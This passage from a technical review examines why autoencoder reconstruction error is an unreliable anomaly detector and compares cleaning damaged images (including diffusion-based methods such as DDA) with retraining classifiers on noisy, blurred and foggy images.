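The detector treated noisy images almost exactly like clean ones, as intended. In the same MNIST test, a plain autoencoder modelled on MagNet had an AUROC of 0.61 on noise, so it was somewhat more likely to mistake noise for an attack. But the noise was too weak to do much harm, raising the classifier's error rate on CIFAR-10 only from 8.9% to 9.4%. Qin and colleagues tested noise that did cause mistakes, and their detectors caught essentially all the noisy digits that the classifiers misread. The drop in detection performance from MNIST to CIFAR-10 is more worrying, because an AUROC of 0.78 against a standard attack is poor for a detector.

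### Good copies of images the autoencoder never saw

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, asked whether the assumption behind all these detectors, that unfamiliar images copy badly, holds at all. They start with principal component analysis, where a proof is short. Let V be a matrix whose k columns are the directions that the method keeps, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The reconstruction of x, written as a row of numbers, is xVVᵀ. Now take any list c of k numbers and let a = cVᵀ. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

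aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

The point a has zero reconstruction error, and c can be arbitrarily large. A point can start at the edge of the training data and move outwards along the kept directions, arbitrarily far from every training example, while its error stays at zero.

A linear autoencoder has the same flaw. At its best setting, the encoder is VC and the decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C. C and C⁻¹ cancel, leaving the same formula.

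Most current networks aren't linear, but many use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Bouman and Heskes give a simple case in which every training point has two equal coordinates, so one number is enough to encode it. The simplest ReLU autoencoder adds a constant to keep this code positive for all the training points. If these run from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the network will also copy (100, 100) perfectly. More generally, far enough from the data no further ReLU switches on or off, so the network behaves like a single linear map and can also copy points it wasn't trained on. Bouman and Heskes prove this only for the simple case and use experiments for the rest.

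They trained small autoencoders on points in a plane, with 100 points per cluster and a code of one number. With ReLUs, areas of near-perfect reconstruction extended well beyond the data, and in one case the error there was lower than in much of the region the data occupied. The networks also reconstructed points between two clusters well. With sigmoids, which are smooth functions that flatten out at both ends, the areas of low error did not extend beyond the data in this way, but there was still a strip of low error between the clusters. This agrees with the theory for denoising autoencoders, in which the error falls to zero halfway between two clusters.

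The proof is less worrying for images because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. Image autoencoders also often end in a sigmoid, which Bouman and Heskes say reduces the problem. They therefore tested a convolutional autoencoder on MNIST with a two-number code, so that they could plot the codes in two dimensions. They trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7, decoded points from across the plot into images, and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed each image. One point outside the region of the training codes produced a shape that shared strokes with the three digits but was none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. In a second network, trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for every training image.

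No threshold on the error could catch either of these images without also flagging the entire training set. Another area of low error, at the edge of the 1s, contained an unusually slanted 1, which a user would presumably want the detector to accept. The autoencoder's ability to copy new images is therefore partly desirable, but it has no information about which new images its user would consider ordinary.

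Bouman and Heskes deliberately searched for these failures, so their results show that the failures exist but not how often they occur. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, reran the network trained on 4, 5 and 7 and found that its error separated those digits from the other seven with an AUROC of 0.866, which is fairly good on average despite the failures. With a code of nine numbers instead of two, the AUROC was 0.893, but some digits remained much harder to detect than others. The error was large for an 8 but small for a 1, apparently because a network that can reconstruct 4s, 5s and 7s can also reconstruct a 1.

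Bouman and Heskes found failures with some choices of digits and random starting weights but not others. Sometimes a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. They conclude that the error is "not a reliable proxy" for how anomalous an image is, especially when training does nothing to limit reconstruction outside the data. They advise users to search a trained network for anomalies it reconstructs well before trusting it. For longer codes, where nobody can inspect every point, they suggest searching with an attack algorithm.

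### Blur and low contrast

Smooth alterations can lower the error instead of raising it. *Neural Image Compression* points out that most of the variation in natural images is in broad, gradual changes of brightness, so an autoencoder with limited capacity tends to discard fine texture. Blurring removes that texture before the image reaches the autoencoder, which makes the image easier to reconstruct. In the earlier example with 1,000 fine coordinates, an ordinary image had a squared error of about 1.6. If we set all the fine coordinates to zero, the error almost vanishes, and the detector rates the damaged image as more normal than the ordinary one.

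Yamaç and colleagues trained several autoencoders on 8,693 clean, high-quality photographs and tested them on kinds of damage that were not in the training data for the plain and variational versions. One kind was motion blur, which came from averaging successive frames of real video.

| Alteration | Test settings | AUROC, plain autoencoder | AUROC, variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
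| Blur | 7 | 0.568 | 0.133 |
| Rain | 5 | 0.440 | 0.791 |
| Underwater haze and colour shift | 3 | 0.295 | 0.449 |

Both detectors were nearly perfect on noise, but both failed on blur. The variational autoencoder gave the clean image a higher error than the blurred one in most pairs. Its reconstruction quality rose from 27.6 decibels on clean frames to 37.0 on the most blurred ones, a nearly ninefold fall in squared error. The plain autoencoder failed because it copied both kinds of frame almost perfectly, at 63.0 decibels for clean frames and 62.7 for blurred ones, which left little difference in error to detect.

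Detectors based on reconstruction error can also miss mistakes on low-contrast images. Qin and colleagues tested their three networks on 17 kinds of damage to MNIST digits. With reduced contrast, the convolutional networks misclassified more than 70% of the images. The detector missed 45% of those mistakes in the class-conditional version and 67% in the version that used the whole hidden layer. Even an all-black output would be close to a faint digit in pixel distance, so the reconstruction error can be small. The capsule network misclassified 92% of the low-contrast digits, but its detector caught all those mistakes. Blur caused fewer errors, between 7% and 10% of images, but the detectors missed about 40% of the capsule network's mistakes and 63% and 72% of the other two networks' mistakes. They nearly always detected fog, probably because it fills a digit's black background with texture.

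A related fault affects detectors that use a model's estimate of how probable an image is. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that an image's complexity strongly affects these estimates in diffusion models too, and corrects for this by comparing the part of the estimate from low noise levels with the total. A detector could also flag unusually low errors as well as unusually high ones. Graham and colleagues tested a similar two-sided rule on the probability estimates of another generative model trained on CIFAR-10, and it raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.061 to 0.886. The drawback of a two-sided rule is that the allowance for false alarms must cover both ends.

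### Repairs to the detector

Some detectors combine reconstruction error with a measure of how unusual the code is. One such measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a new code to the centre of the training codes, measured in units of their spread in each direction. An image that lies far along a direction the autoencoder keeps may be reconstructed perfectly and still have an extreme code. The linear proof describes this failure of reconstruction error. Other designs change how the image is reconstructed. For example, a memory autoencoder builds every output from stored codes to make it look more like the training data.

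Graham and colleagues compared both with their own method, which uses a diffusion model. The amount of noise added to an image works like a bottleneck, because more noise leaves less of the image for the model to copy. An ordinary autoencoder has one fixed bottleneck, and a size that suits one pair of datasets may not suit another. Their method instead reconstructs each image from 100 noise levels. At each level they measure the squared error and a perceptual distance, which compares the internal activations of a trained network on the two images. They convert each measurement into standard deviations above or below its average on ordinary validation images, and use the mean of all 200 as the score.

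| Trained on → tested against | Plain error | With code distance | Memory autoencoder | Diffusion, one noise level | Diffusion, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 0.750 | 0.949 | 0.569 | 0.918 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.378 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 → faces | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.694 | 0.602 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.501 | 0.509 | 0.503 | 0.542 | 0.632 |

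The code distance improved detection considerably on clothing against digits but hardly at all on house numbers, where improvement was most needed. Only the method with 100 noise levels solved the house-number problem. Part of its gain may come from the perceptual distance, which the version with one noise level did not use. This method was still worse than a plain autoencoder at telling faces from CIFAR-10 photographs, and it was weak on upside-down pictures. It also needs 5,050 runs of the network for each image, while an ordinary autoencoder needs one. These tests swap one dataset for another, so they provide little evidence about detecting fog or a small perturbation added to a familiar photograph.

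Distance in the code can also be used to predict whether the label is wrong. Joppich, Dorn and colleagues (2021), in *Classification and Uncertainty Quantification of Corrupted Data Using Supervised Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder whose code also gives the class. Given a noisy digit, they search for the codes that best explain it and measure how far these lie from the nearest class. This distance separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.904 at the lowest of three noise levels and 0.828 at the highest, where only 58% of the labels were right. Predicting wrong labels is closer to what a user wants than a general measure of how strange an image is. However, someone has to supply a mathematical description of the corruption for the search to work.

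Yamaç and colleagues changed the training instead. For each clean image x they make an altered copy x̃ and add this penalty to the ordinary reconstruction loss:

‖r(x̃) − x‖ + max(0, α‖x̃ − x‖ − ‖r(x̃) − x̃‖)

The first term is the loss of a denoising autoencoder, which pulls the output towards the clean image. The second penalises the network for copying altered images faithfully by pushing the output away from the altered copy. It applies only when the reconstruction error of that copy is less than α times the size of the alteration.

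On photographs, the AUROC rose substantially, to 0.889 for blur, 0.946 for rain and 0.967 for underwater images. A second autoencoder, trained in the same way on the codes of the first, raised these figures by one to two more points. The altered copies used in training included artificial blur, noise and compression but no rain or underwater scenes, so the gains carried over to at least some unfamiliar damage. On CIFAR-10, with one class as ordinary and the other nine as anomalies, the average AUROC rose only from 0.690 to 0.717. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Yamaç and colleagues also decided when to stop training by using a validation set that contained anomalies, which a real user may not have. Their mathematical guarantee holds only near the kinds of alteration sampled in training.

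### The classifier's response to cleaning

Pixel error does not measure whether the removed detail mattered to the classifier. An alternative is to clean the image, run the classifier on both versions and measure how much its output changes. One of MagNet's detectors does this with an autoencoder. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) uses a simpler cleaner, a median filter that replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The classifiers were deepfake detectors, networks that label a face as real or computer-generated, and the attacks were meant to make fake faces pass as real.

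The signal is |f(T(x)) − f(x)|, where x is the image, f is the classifier's raw score and T is the filter. In a small trial with one classifier, the average change was 31 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones. Kim and colleagues nearly missed this gap because they first worked with probabilities, which are so close to 0 or 1 at extreme scores that rounding removes most of the difference.

Of six classifiers built on the same pretrained network, EFFORT was best at separating attacked images from clean ones, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.98 across four sources of fakes. The 0.98 came from attacks that the team had made for its own competition entry. The other five classifiers had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.91. Kim and colleagues expected a stronger signal in classifiers that had changed less from the shared network, but the results did not support this. They don't know why EFFORT did so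 well.

JPEG compression badly weakened the signal. On face-swap fakes, EFFORT's AUROC fell from 0.89 without compression to 0.68 at a JPEG quality of 80 out of 100. At a quality of 70, it was 0.47, no better than guessing. Compression already smooths an image, which leaves less of the attack for the filter to remove.

Two other signals that the team tried did well in small trials but poorly on the 24,404-image competition test set. The first was the pattern of changes in eight detectors' outputs when they were given cropped versions of an image. It reached an AUROC of 0.981, but on the test set it raised false alarms on 87% of the most heavily compressed real images. The second used Mahalanobis distances at five depths of a network and reached an AUROC of 1.000 in a trial with 100 images per category. It detected nothing on the full test set because the images there were more varied, which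 made typical distances almost seven times larger than in the trial and the decision rule useless.

### When altered images are rare

Laboratory tests usually contain about as many altered images as ordinary ones. Suppose instead that 1 image in 1,000 is altered, and that a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 images, it would flag 90 of the 100 altered ones and 999 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so about 92% of its 1,089 alarms would be false.

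If one in 1,000 images were altered, 98% of the alarms would be false at the 5% false positive rate that Qin and colleagues used, even if the detector caught every altered image. A detector that caught 90% of altered images would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half its alarms to be correct.

Few of the results above come near even the 1% example. If the errors of altered and ordinary images followed two bell curves of equal width, 90% detection at a 1% false positive rate would require an AUROC of about 0.995. Under the same assumption, the AUROC of 0.78 that Kalaria and colleagues measured for PGD on CIFAR-10 would mean catching about 11% of the attacked images at that false positive rate, and nearly 99% of the alarms would be false. That many false alarms would be more tolerable if each one only prompted a request for a second photograph than if it stopped a production line.

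Kim and colleagues made a mistake of this kind with their competition entry, which had to tell fake faces from real ones. They chose a threshold that added 825 correct detections and 392 false alarms in their calibration set. The added detections outnumbered the false alarms only because the set contained 5,000 fakes and 2,000 real images. The threshold caught another 16.5% of the fakes but wrongly flagged another 19.6% of the real images, so it lowers accuracy on a balanced test. In the competition, their system labelled only 43% to 57% of real images correctly.

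### Alterations that nobody tested

A false positive rate can be estimated from ordinary images alone, as long as later images resemble them, but a detection rate depends on which alterations are tested. The plain autoencoder of Yamaç and colleagues appeared perfect on added noise but did worse than chance on rain and underwater scenes. Its average AUROC over all 16 settings was 0.504, but that average depends on the choice of settings, which included seven kinds of blur and one of noise.

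Adding more test images reduces uncertainty only about the alterations tested. Someone chose those alterations rather than sampling them at random from what will occur later, so the margin of error does not apply to other alterations. Leaving whole families of damage out of training, as Yamaç and colleagues did with rain, is a better check, but it still covers only the damage that researchers think to test.

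The search that Bouman and Heskes recommend looks for any image that the network copies too well, so it relies less on people thinking of the right images to test. Finding one proves that the detector can miss images it should catch, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it can't, particularly for photographs, where the space to search is enormous. The images that the network copied too well changed with the random starting weights and even during training, so a retrained network needs a new search.

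## Experiments on classifying noisy, blurred and weather-damaged images after cleaning

A cleaned photograph can look much better than the damaged one and still be misclassified, so a cleaning method should be judged by the classifier's accuracy on the cleaned images. Whether cleaning is worthwhile also depends on how it compares with training the classifier on damaged images. Researchers can compare the two approaches by training one classifier on clean images and another on damaged images, then testing each on both damaged and restored images.

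### Cleaning the image or retraining the classifier

Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification*, tested three of the four combinations. They started from Caltech-256, a set of 30,607 photographs in 257 classes, and made hazy, underwater, motion-blurred and fish-eye versions at six strengths each. They simulated haze with a physical formula that changes each pixel value J to t·J + (1 − t)·A, where A is the brightness of the air and t falls from 1 towards 0 as the haze thickens or the object gets further away.

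Separate algorithms restored the hazy, blurred and fish-eye images. None was an autoencoder, but the same comparison can be made for any cleaning method. The classifier was VGGNet-16, a convolutional network that labelled 81.0% of clean images correctly.

| Damage | Trained on clean, tested on damaged | Trained on clean, tested on restored | Trained and tested on the same damage |
|---|---|---|---|
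| Haze, medium | 61.3% | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| Haze, heaviest | 33.0% | 43.0% | 67.8% |
| Motion blur, mildest | 45.1% | 50.3% | 72.6% |
| Motion blur, heaviest | 11.2% | 12.0% | 59.0% |
| Fish-eye, mildest | 25.4% | 20.0% | 73.7% |

Restoring the images raised accuracy by about 10 points for haze and almost not at all for heavy blur, while correcting fish-eye distortion lowered it. Training the classifier on damaged images worked better than restoration in every case. It also reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly when the training set included all strengths of haze. That classifier scored 69.2% on the heaviest haze and 79.7% with no haze.

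Pei and colleagues reason that restoring an image adds no information to it. Restoration can still help a classifier trained only on clean photographs, because that classifier is far from optimal on hazy ones, and Turgeman and Tirer's theorem allows for a gain in such cases.

Lin (2021), in *Learning Degraded Image Classification with Restoration Data Fidelity*, tested all four combinations using Gaussian noise on the same photographs. To clean the images, Lin trained DnCNN, a convolutional network, to recover original images from noisy ones, as one would train a denoising autoencoder. The classifier was ResNet-50, which Lin retrained for the rows marked "noisy" and "restored" on a mixture of noise levels that included clean images.

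| Trained on | Tested on | No noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Noisy | 83.2% | 62.8% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| Clean | Restored | 83.2% | 77.4% | 56.1% | 30.3% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 79.3% | 77.9% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Noisy | Restored | 79.2% | 77.1% | 68.9% | 55.6% |
| Restored | Noisy | 80.8% | 69.5% | 22.0% | 3.5% |
| Restored | Restored | 80.9% | 79.1% | 74.0% | 67.2% |

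For the classifier trained on clean images, cleaning raised accuracy by almost 29 points at the highest noise level and did not lower it when there was no noise. This is about the most favourable evidence for cleaning, because the denoiser had trained on exactly the noise in the test. Even so, the result was less than half of what training on noisy images achieved. When the classifier had trained on noisy images, cleaning lowered its accuracy by nearly 11 points. Lin suggests that the way this classifier handles noise conflicts with the denoiser's.

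The last row helps explain the shortfall. At σ = 0.5, a classifier trained on restored images labels 67.2% of them correctly, so denoising preserves most of what a classifier needs. The classifier trained on clean images labels only 30.3% correctly, apparently because restored images still look different from its training images. If the classifier isn't retrained, the cleaner therefore has to preserve the object and also produce images that resemble ordinary photographs.

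In *Fidelity Estimation Improves Noisy-Image Classification with Pretrained Networks*, Lin, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) sought to improve the classification of restored images without changing the classifier's weights. Their method, FG-NIC, adds a network that estimates how accurately the denoiser has restored each pixel. This fidelity is defined as F = 1 − (average absolute difference between the restored and the original pixel over the three colours). Unlike reconstruction error, fidelity depends on the undamaged original. Small extra layers then use the fidelity map to strengthen or weaken the classifier's internal activations in different parts of the image.

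Averaged over five noise levels, ResNet-50 scored 23.3% on noisy images, 52.3% on restored ones and 68.7% with FG-NIC's estimated fidelity map. Retraining on noisy images gave 73.0%. With the true map, which requires the clean original, the score was 76.1%, so the classifier benefits from information about where the cleaner has failed. FG-NIC falls between cleaning alone and retraining the classifier, because its extra layers need training on labelled noisy images.

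### Diffusion-Driven Adaptation

A designer often doesn't know what damage to expect. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, therefore used a diffusion model trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their method, Diffusion-Driven Adaptation (DDA), changes neither the diffusion model nor the classifier, and it handles each image separately:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the received image x, typically up to step 50 of the noising process.
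2. Apply the diffusion model once to get a slightly less noisy image, x′. Use the same noise estimate to calculate a guess x̂ at the finished picture.
3. Make coarse copies of x and x̂ by shrinking each to a quarter of its width and height and enlarging it again, which removes fine detail. If φ stands for this operation, replace x′ with x′ − w·∇‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖, where w sets the size of the correction. This moves the picture towards one with the same broad layout as the input.
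4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.
5. Run the classifier on both the original input and the cleaned image, average the two sets of class scores, and choose the class with the highest average.

The coarse copy preserves the picture's layout, which should ease the trade-off in choosing a noise level. On images with shot noise, ResNet-50's accuracy was 19.5% after noising and denoising alone and 48.7% when the coarse copy guided the denoising. But on glass blur, the guidance lowered accuracy from 13.9% to 12.0%.

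ResNet-50 labels 76.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, Gao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 18.7% without treatment and 29.7% with DDA. They also tested DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues designed to counter adversarial attacks. DiffPure adds and removes noise without a coarse copy of the image to guide it, and it lowered accuracy to 16.8%.

They repeated the test with Swin and ConvNeXt, two newer families of classifier. Swin uses the transformer design, and ConvNeXt is an updated convolutional network. T and B stand for the tiny and base sizes.

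| Classifier | Untreated | DiffPure | DDA, cleaned image only | DDA, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 16.8% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 24.8% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 28.8% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| Swin-B | 40.5% | 28.9% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 32.7% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

The fourth column gives the results for cleaning in the strict sense, where the cleaned image replaces the input. Here DDA helps ResNet-50 a lot, makes no difference to ConvNeXt-T and harms the two larger classifiers. All five classifiers gain when DDA averages the scores for the original and cleaned images, presumably because a classifier often makes its mistakes on different images before and after cleaning.

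### Noise, blur and fog

Most of DDA's benefit comes from removing noise. *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested DDA with ResNet-50 on 500 images per corruption at severity 5. The rows below are ordered from the largest gain to the largest loss.

| Corruption | Untreated | DiffPure | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 5.0% | 50.4% |
| Impulse noise | 6.0% | 4.4% | 49.6% |
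| Shot noise | 8.2% | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Elastic stretching | 14.6% | 18.6% | 34.2% |
| Pixelation | 30.4% | 24.6% | 47.8% |
| JPEG compression | 43.2% | 43.2% | 50.2% |
| Frost | 20.8% | 12.8% | 27.6% |
| Glass blur | 5.8% | 6.2% | 10.2% |
| Snow | 16.8% | 10.0% | 19.4% |
| Zoom blur | 21.2% | 9.8% | 23.4% |
| Defocus blur | 12.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Motion blur | 12.8% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 42.6% | 55.0% |
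| Low contrast | 3.0% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 1.6% | 18.6% |
| Average | 18.4% | 12.9% | 31.1% |

The three kinds of noise account for about 70% of DDA's total gain. Over the other twelve corruptions, the average rises only from 21.4% to 26.2%. With 500 images per row, differences of two or three points may be due to chance, so the small loss on fog is not very informative by itself. DiffPure's average is about four points below the one Gao and colleagues measured, too large a gap to be due to chance, so the settings probably differed.

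The problem with fog is clearer when scores are not averaged. Raman, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Turn Down the Noise*, ran DDA on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 and used only the classifier's prediction for the cleaned image. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 66.9% on Gaussian noise, but it fell from 74.0% to 60.9% on fog and from 53.3% to 38.8% on low contrast. It also fell slightly on defocus and motion blur.

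The coarse copy is part of the explanation. Noise is fine-grained, so shrinking the image averages most of it away, but fog is broad and smooth enough to survive the shrinking, and the guidance then pulls the output back towards the foggy input. Yu and colleagues show a frost-covered photograph of a European fire salamander that ResNet-50 mistakes for a garden spider, with the salamander still among its five most likely labels. After DDA strengthens the frost pattern, the top label becomes "spider web" and the salamander drops out of the top 25.

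But the coarse copy can't be the whole explanation, because DiffPure doesn't use one and still reached only 1.6% accuracy on fog. Fog and low contrast both shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. If contrast falls to a fifth of its normal level, the noise added in the first step is five times as strong relative to the remaining detail, and the denoiser may erase the object or replace it with another.

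Another reason, Gao and colleagues suggest, is that the diffusion model may treat a foggy picture as a natural one. ImageNet contains hazy and low-contrast photographs, and if the model treats these as fairly probable, it will do little to make a foggy picture clearer.

Raman and colleagues also measured how far each set of images was from clean CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a linear classifier to tell each set from the clean photographs and converted its success into a score from 0 (indistinguishable) to 2 (perfectly separable). Cleaning reduced the score from 1.17 to 0.42 for Gaussian noise, but barely changed it for fog (0.99 to 1.00) and low contrast (1.29 to 1.31).

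The same measurements show that distance is an unreliable guide to damage. Images with altered brightness were the furthest from clean ones, at 1.65, yet the classifier mislabelled only 9.3% of them. A detector that flagged images by this distance would flag altered brightness most often, even though it did the least harm to classification.

DDA's settings can be adjusted for a particular kind of damage, but usually at the expense of another. With ResNet-50, Gao and colleagues varied how much the coarse copy shrinks the image:

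| Shrinking factor | Shot noise | Glass blur | Elastic stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4% | 9.5% | 22.2% |
| 4 (standard) | 48.7% | 12.0% | 32.3% |
| 8 | 40.4% | 19.7% | 41.6% |

A larger factor lets the diffusion model change more of the image. This helps when the damage has displaced or smeared the details, but hurts when the details are still in the right place and only obscured by noise. Anyone choosing the factor in advance has to guess which kind of damage will be more common.

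### Why another paper found no gain from DDA

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GDA*, report much less favourable results for DDA. In their detailed results, ResNet-50's average accuracy is 37.3% on untreated images, 36.9% with DDA and 15.8% with DiffPure. Gao and colleagues found an 11-point gain with DDA, but the two tests differ in two ways.

The averages from Tsai and colleagues cover only severity 3, while the earlier ones cover only severity 5, so accuracy on uncleaned images is about twice as high in their results. They also ran DDA with 10 denoising steps instead of 50, which cut the time per image from 13.5 seconds to 2.1.

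| Corruption group, severity 3 | Untreated | DDA, 10 steps | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 23.6% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| Blur | 30.5% | 26.8% | 9.3% |
| Weather | 45.1% | 39.7% | 11.4% |
| Digital | 50.1% | 47.9% | 25.6% |

DDA still gained about 10 points on noise but lost accuracy on everything else. (The paper's main table gives 38.9% for the same DDA run, which would be a small gain, but the four groups average 36.9%. Counting all 15 corruptions equally gives 38.2% untreated and 37.2% with DDA, so the loss doesn't depend on how one averages.)

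Lower severity probably explains some of the difference, because milder damage leaves less to repair while cleaning still removes about as much detail. The number of steps can matter even more. In another test in the same paper, on ImageNet-Rendition, a set of paintings, toys and other depictions of ImageNet objects, ResNet-50 scored 37.0% without cleaning, 42.0% after 50-step DDA and 24.2% after 10-step DDA.

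The severity-3 table doesn't separate the two effects, so it doesn't show whether the full 50-step version helps with moderate damage. At severity 5, Tsai and colleagues list the same figures as Gao and colleagues for the untreated classifier, DiffPure and DDA.

GDA, the paper's own method, replaces the coarse copy with three kinds of guidance. The first favours images that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, rates as similar to a phrase such as "real photo". The second keeps each patch of the image close to the corresponding patch of the input. The third favours images that the classifier labels confidently and consistently when they are slightly altered. GDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 41.7% at severity 3 and 31.8% at severity 5. The severity 5 figure is only about two points above DDA's, and the advantage with ConvNeXt-T was 0.6 points.

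### Later cleaners and stronger classifiers

DDA is now an old method, but the alternatives have not replaced it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) still gives it as a main example of cleaning images with diffusion, along with Decorruptor, a faster method from 2024.

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation*, built Decorruptor from an image-editing model that works on a compressed code of the picture. They damaged ImageNet photographs, for example by mixing in fractals, and trained the model to recover the originals in response to the instruction "Clean the image". A condensed version needs only four steps to clean an image. Because the output varies from run to run, they clean each image several times and average the classifier's predictions. They then average that result with the prediction for the uncleaned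 image.

ResNet-50 reached 34.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with eight cleaned versions of each image, compared with 29.7% for DDA. Much of the gain comes from using several versions. With the four-step model, accuracy was 27.5% with one cleaned version and 32.8% with four. The four versions together took 0.14 seconds per image, compared with 19.5 seconds for DDA on the same hardware, so speed is no longer a strong objection to cleaning with diffusion.

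The improvement was larger on ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten corruptions that its creators chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4% but slightly lowered ConvNeXt-T's, from 47.2% to 46.3%. Decorruptor raised the two accuracies to 47.1% and 58.6%. Some of that gain may come from the training fractals resembling the test's artificial patterns, but the result does suggest that a cleaner benefits from training on varied damage rather than only on clean photographs and Gaussian noise.

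Better selection among candidate cleaned images has helped less. SteeringTTA (Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps four candidates during denoising and favours those that the classifier confidently assigns to one of its original guesses. It averaged 31.6%, half a point above DDA. Even when the researchers used the true label to guide selection, which is impossible in practice, the average was only 33.5%, with 18.2% on fog and 2.2% on low contrast. This suggests that the diffusion model rarely produces a good clear version of a foggy image to select. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that diffusion-based purifiers are more sensitive to colour changes than other purifiers.

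Stronger classifiers gain less from these methods. With averaged scores, DDA's gain at severity 5 falls from 11.0 points for ResNet-50 to 3.8 for ConvNeXt-B. A version of ConvNeXt-B first trained on a much larger set of images gains 3.7 points, from 51.7% to 55.4%. Decorruptor's gain with eight cleaned versions falls from 15.5 points for ResNet-50 to 4.2 for ConvNeXt-B.

When CLIP was used as the classifier, DDA lowered its accuracy in all three tests that Tsai and colleagues ran, including from 50.7% to 44.9% on sketches. Those tests involve changes of style rather than damage. GDA improved CLIP's results, but it also uses CLIP to guide the cleaning. Most of these classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, so the benefit for the best current ones is uncertain, though the trend suggests it would be small.

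Researchers have had larger gains from updating the classifier as damaged images arrive. *Exploring Structured Semantic Priors Underlying Diffusion Score for Test-time Adaptation* (2025) uses a diffusion model to do this and reports gains on ImageNet-C of 21.9 points for ResNet-50 and 15.7 for the large ConvNeXt-L. But this gives up the advantage of an unchanged classifier, and accuracy can depend heavily on how the images are batched and ordered. Gao and colleagues tested Tent, which adjusts a small part of the classifier to make its predictions more confident. With Tent, ResNet-50 reached 37.8% when images with the same corruption arrived in shuffled batches of 64. It scored 11.4% when they arrived one at a time and 10.4% when the batches were sorted by class, both well below the unchanged classifier's 18.7% on uncleaned images. DDA's 29.7% doesn't depend on the order because it cleans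 each image separately.

### Artificial and real damage

The main advantage of artificial corruption is that researchers have the undamaged original. They can give the classifier clean, damaged and restored versions of the same photograph and attribute any change in the label to the damage or the cleaning. They can also set the severity of the damage and measure exactly what the cleaner failed to recover, as Lin and colleagues did with the true fidelity map.

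Pei and colleagues collected 4,610 real hazy photographs and 3,000 clear ones in the same 20 classes. VGGNet-16, trained on the clear photographs, labelled 98.0% of new clear ones correctly but only 62.3% of the hazy ones. The two sets show different scenes, so some of that drop may have nothing to do with haze. Training on real hazy photographs raised accuracy on hazy ones to 81.2%. Pei and colleagues applied haze removal only to images with artificial haze, so the 10-point gain from restoration may not carry over to real haze.

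Cleaning probably works less well on real photographs than results on artificial noise suggest. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise that is independent at every pixel, and ImageNet-C includes this same noise as one of its 15 corruptions. In a finished photograph, the camera's processing and JPEG compression have usually spread the noise across neighbouring pixels. A real photograph may also be dark, noisy and blurred at once, whereas each image in ImageNet-C has only one kind of damage.

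An average over 15 corruptions also weights them equally, as if they were equally common. DDA could help far more than the average suggests when a camera's images are mostly damaged by sensor noise. But for an equal mix of images with fog, low contrast, defocus and motion blur, the results of Yu and colleagues imply that DDA lowers accuracy from 12.3% to 11.7%.

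## Experiments with adversarial images made without knowledge of the autoencoder

Between 2014 and 2019, researchers ran most of the early experiments on this defence with attackers who did not know about the autoencoder. These attackers are the easiest to defend against because their attacks are not designed to make the perturbation survive reconstruction.

Testing a defence on adversarial images made without knowledge of the autoencoder is more informative when the defence fails than when it passes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) uses this test as a first step, because a detector that misses these images will also fail against attackers who know about it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the test "an absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for treating the unaware attacker as a threat worth studying, since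 a designer can't expect to keep the design of a defence secret. The experiments still measure how much of an ordinary adversarial perturbation the autoencoder removes, and whether the remainder misleads the classifier.

### The first tests, on handwritten digits

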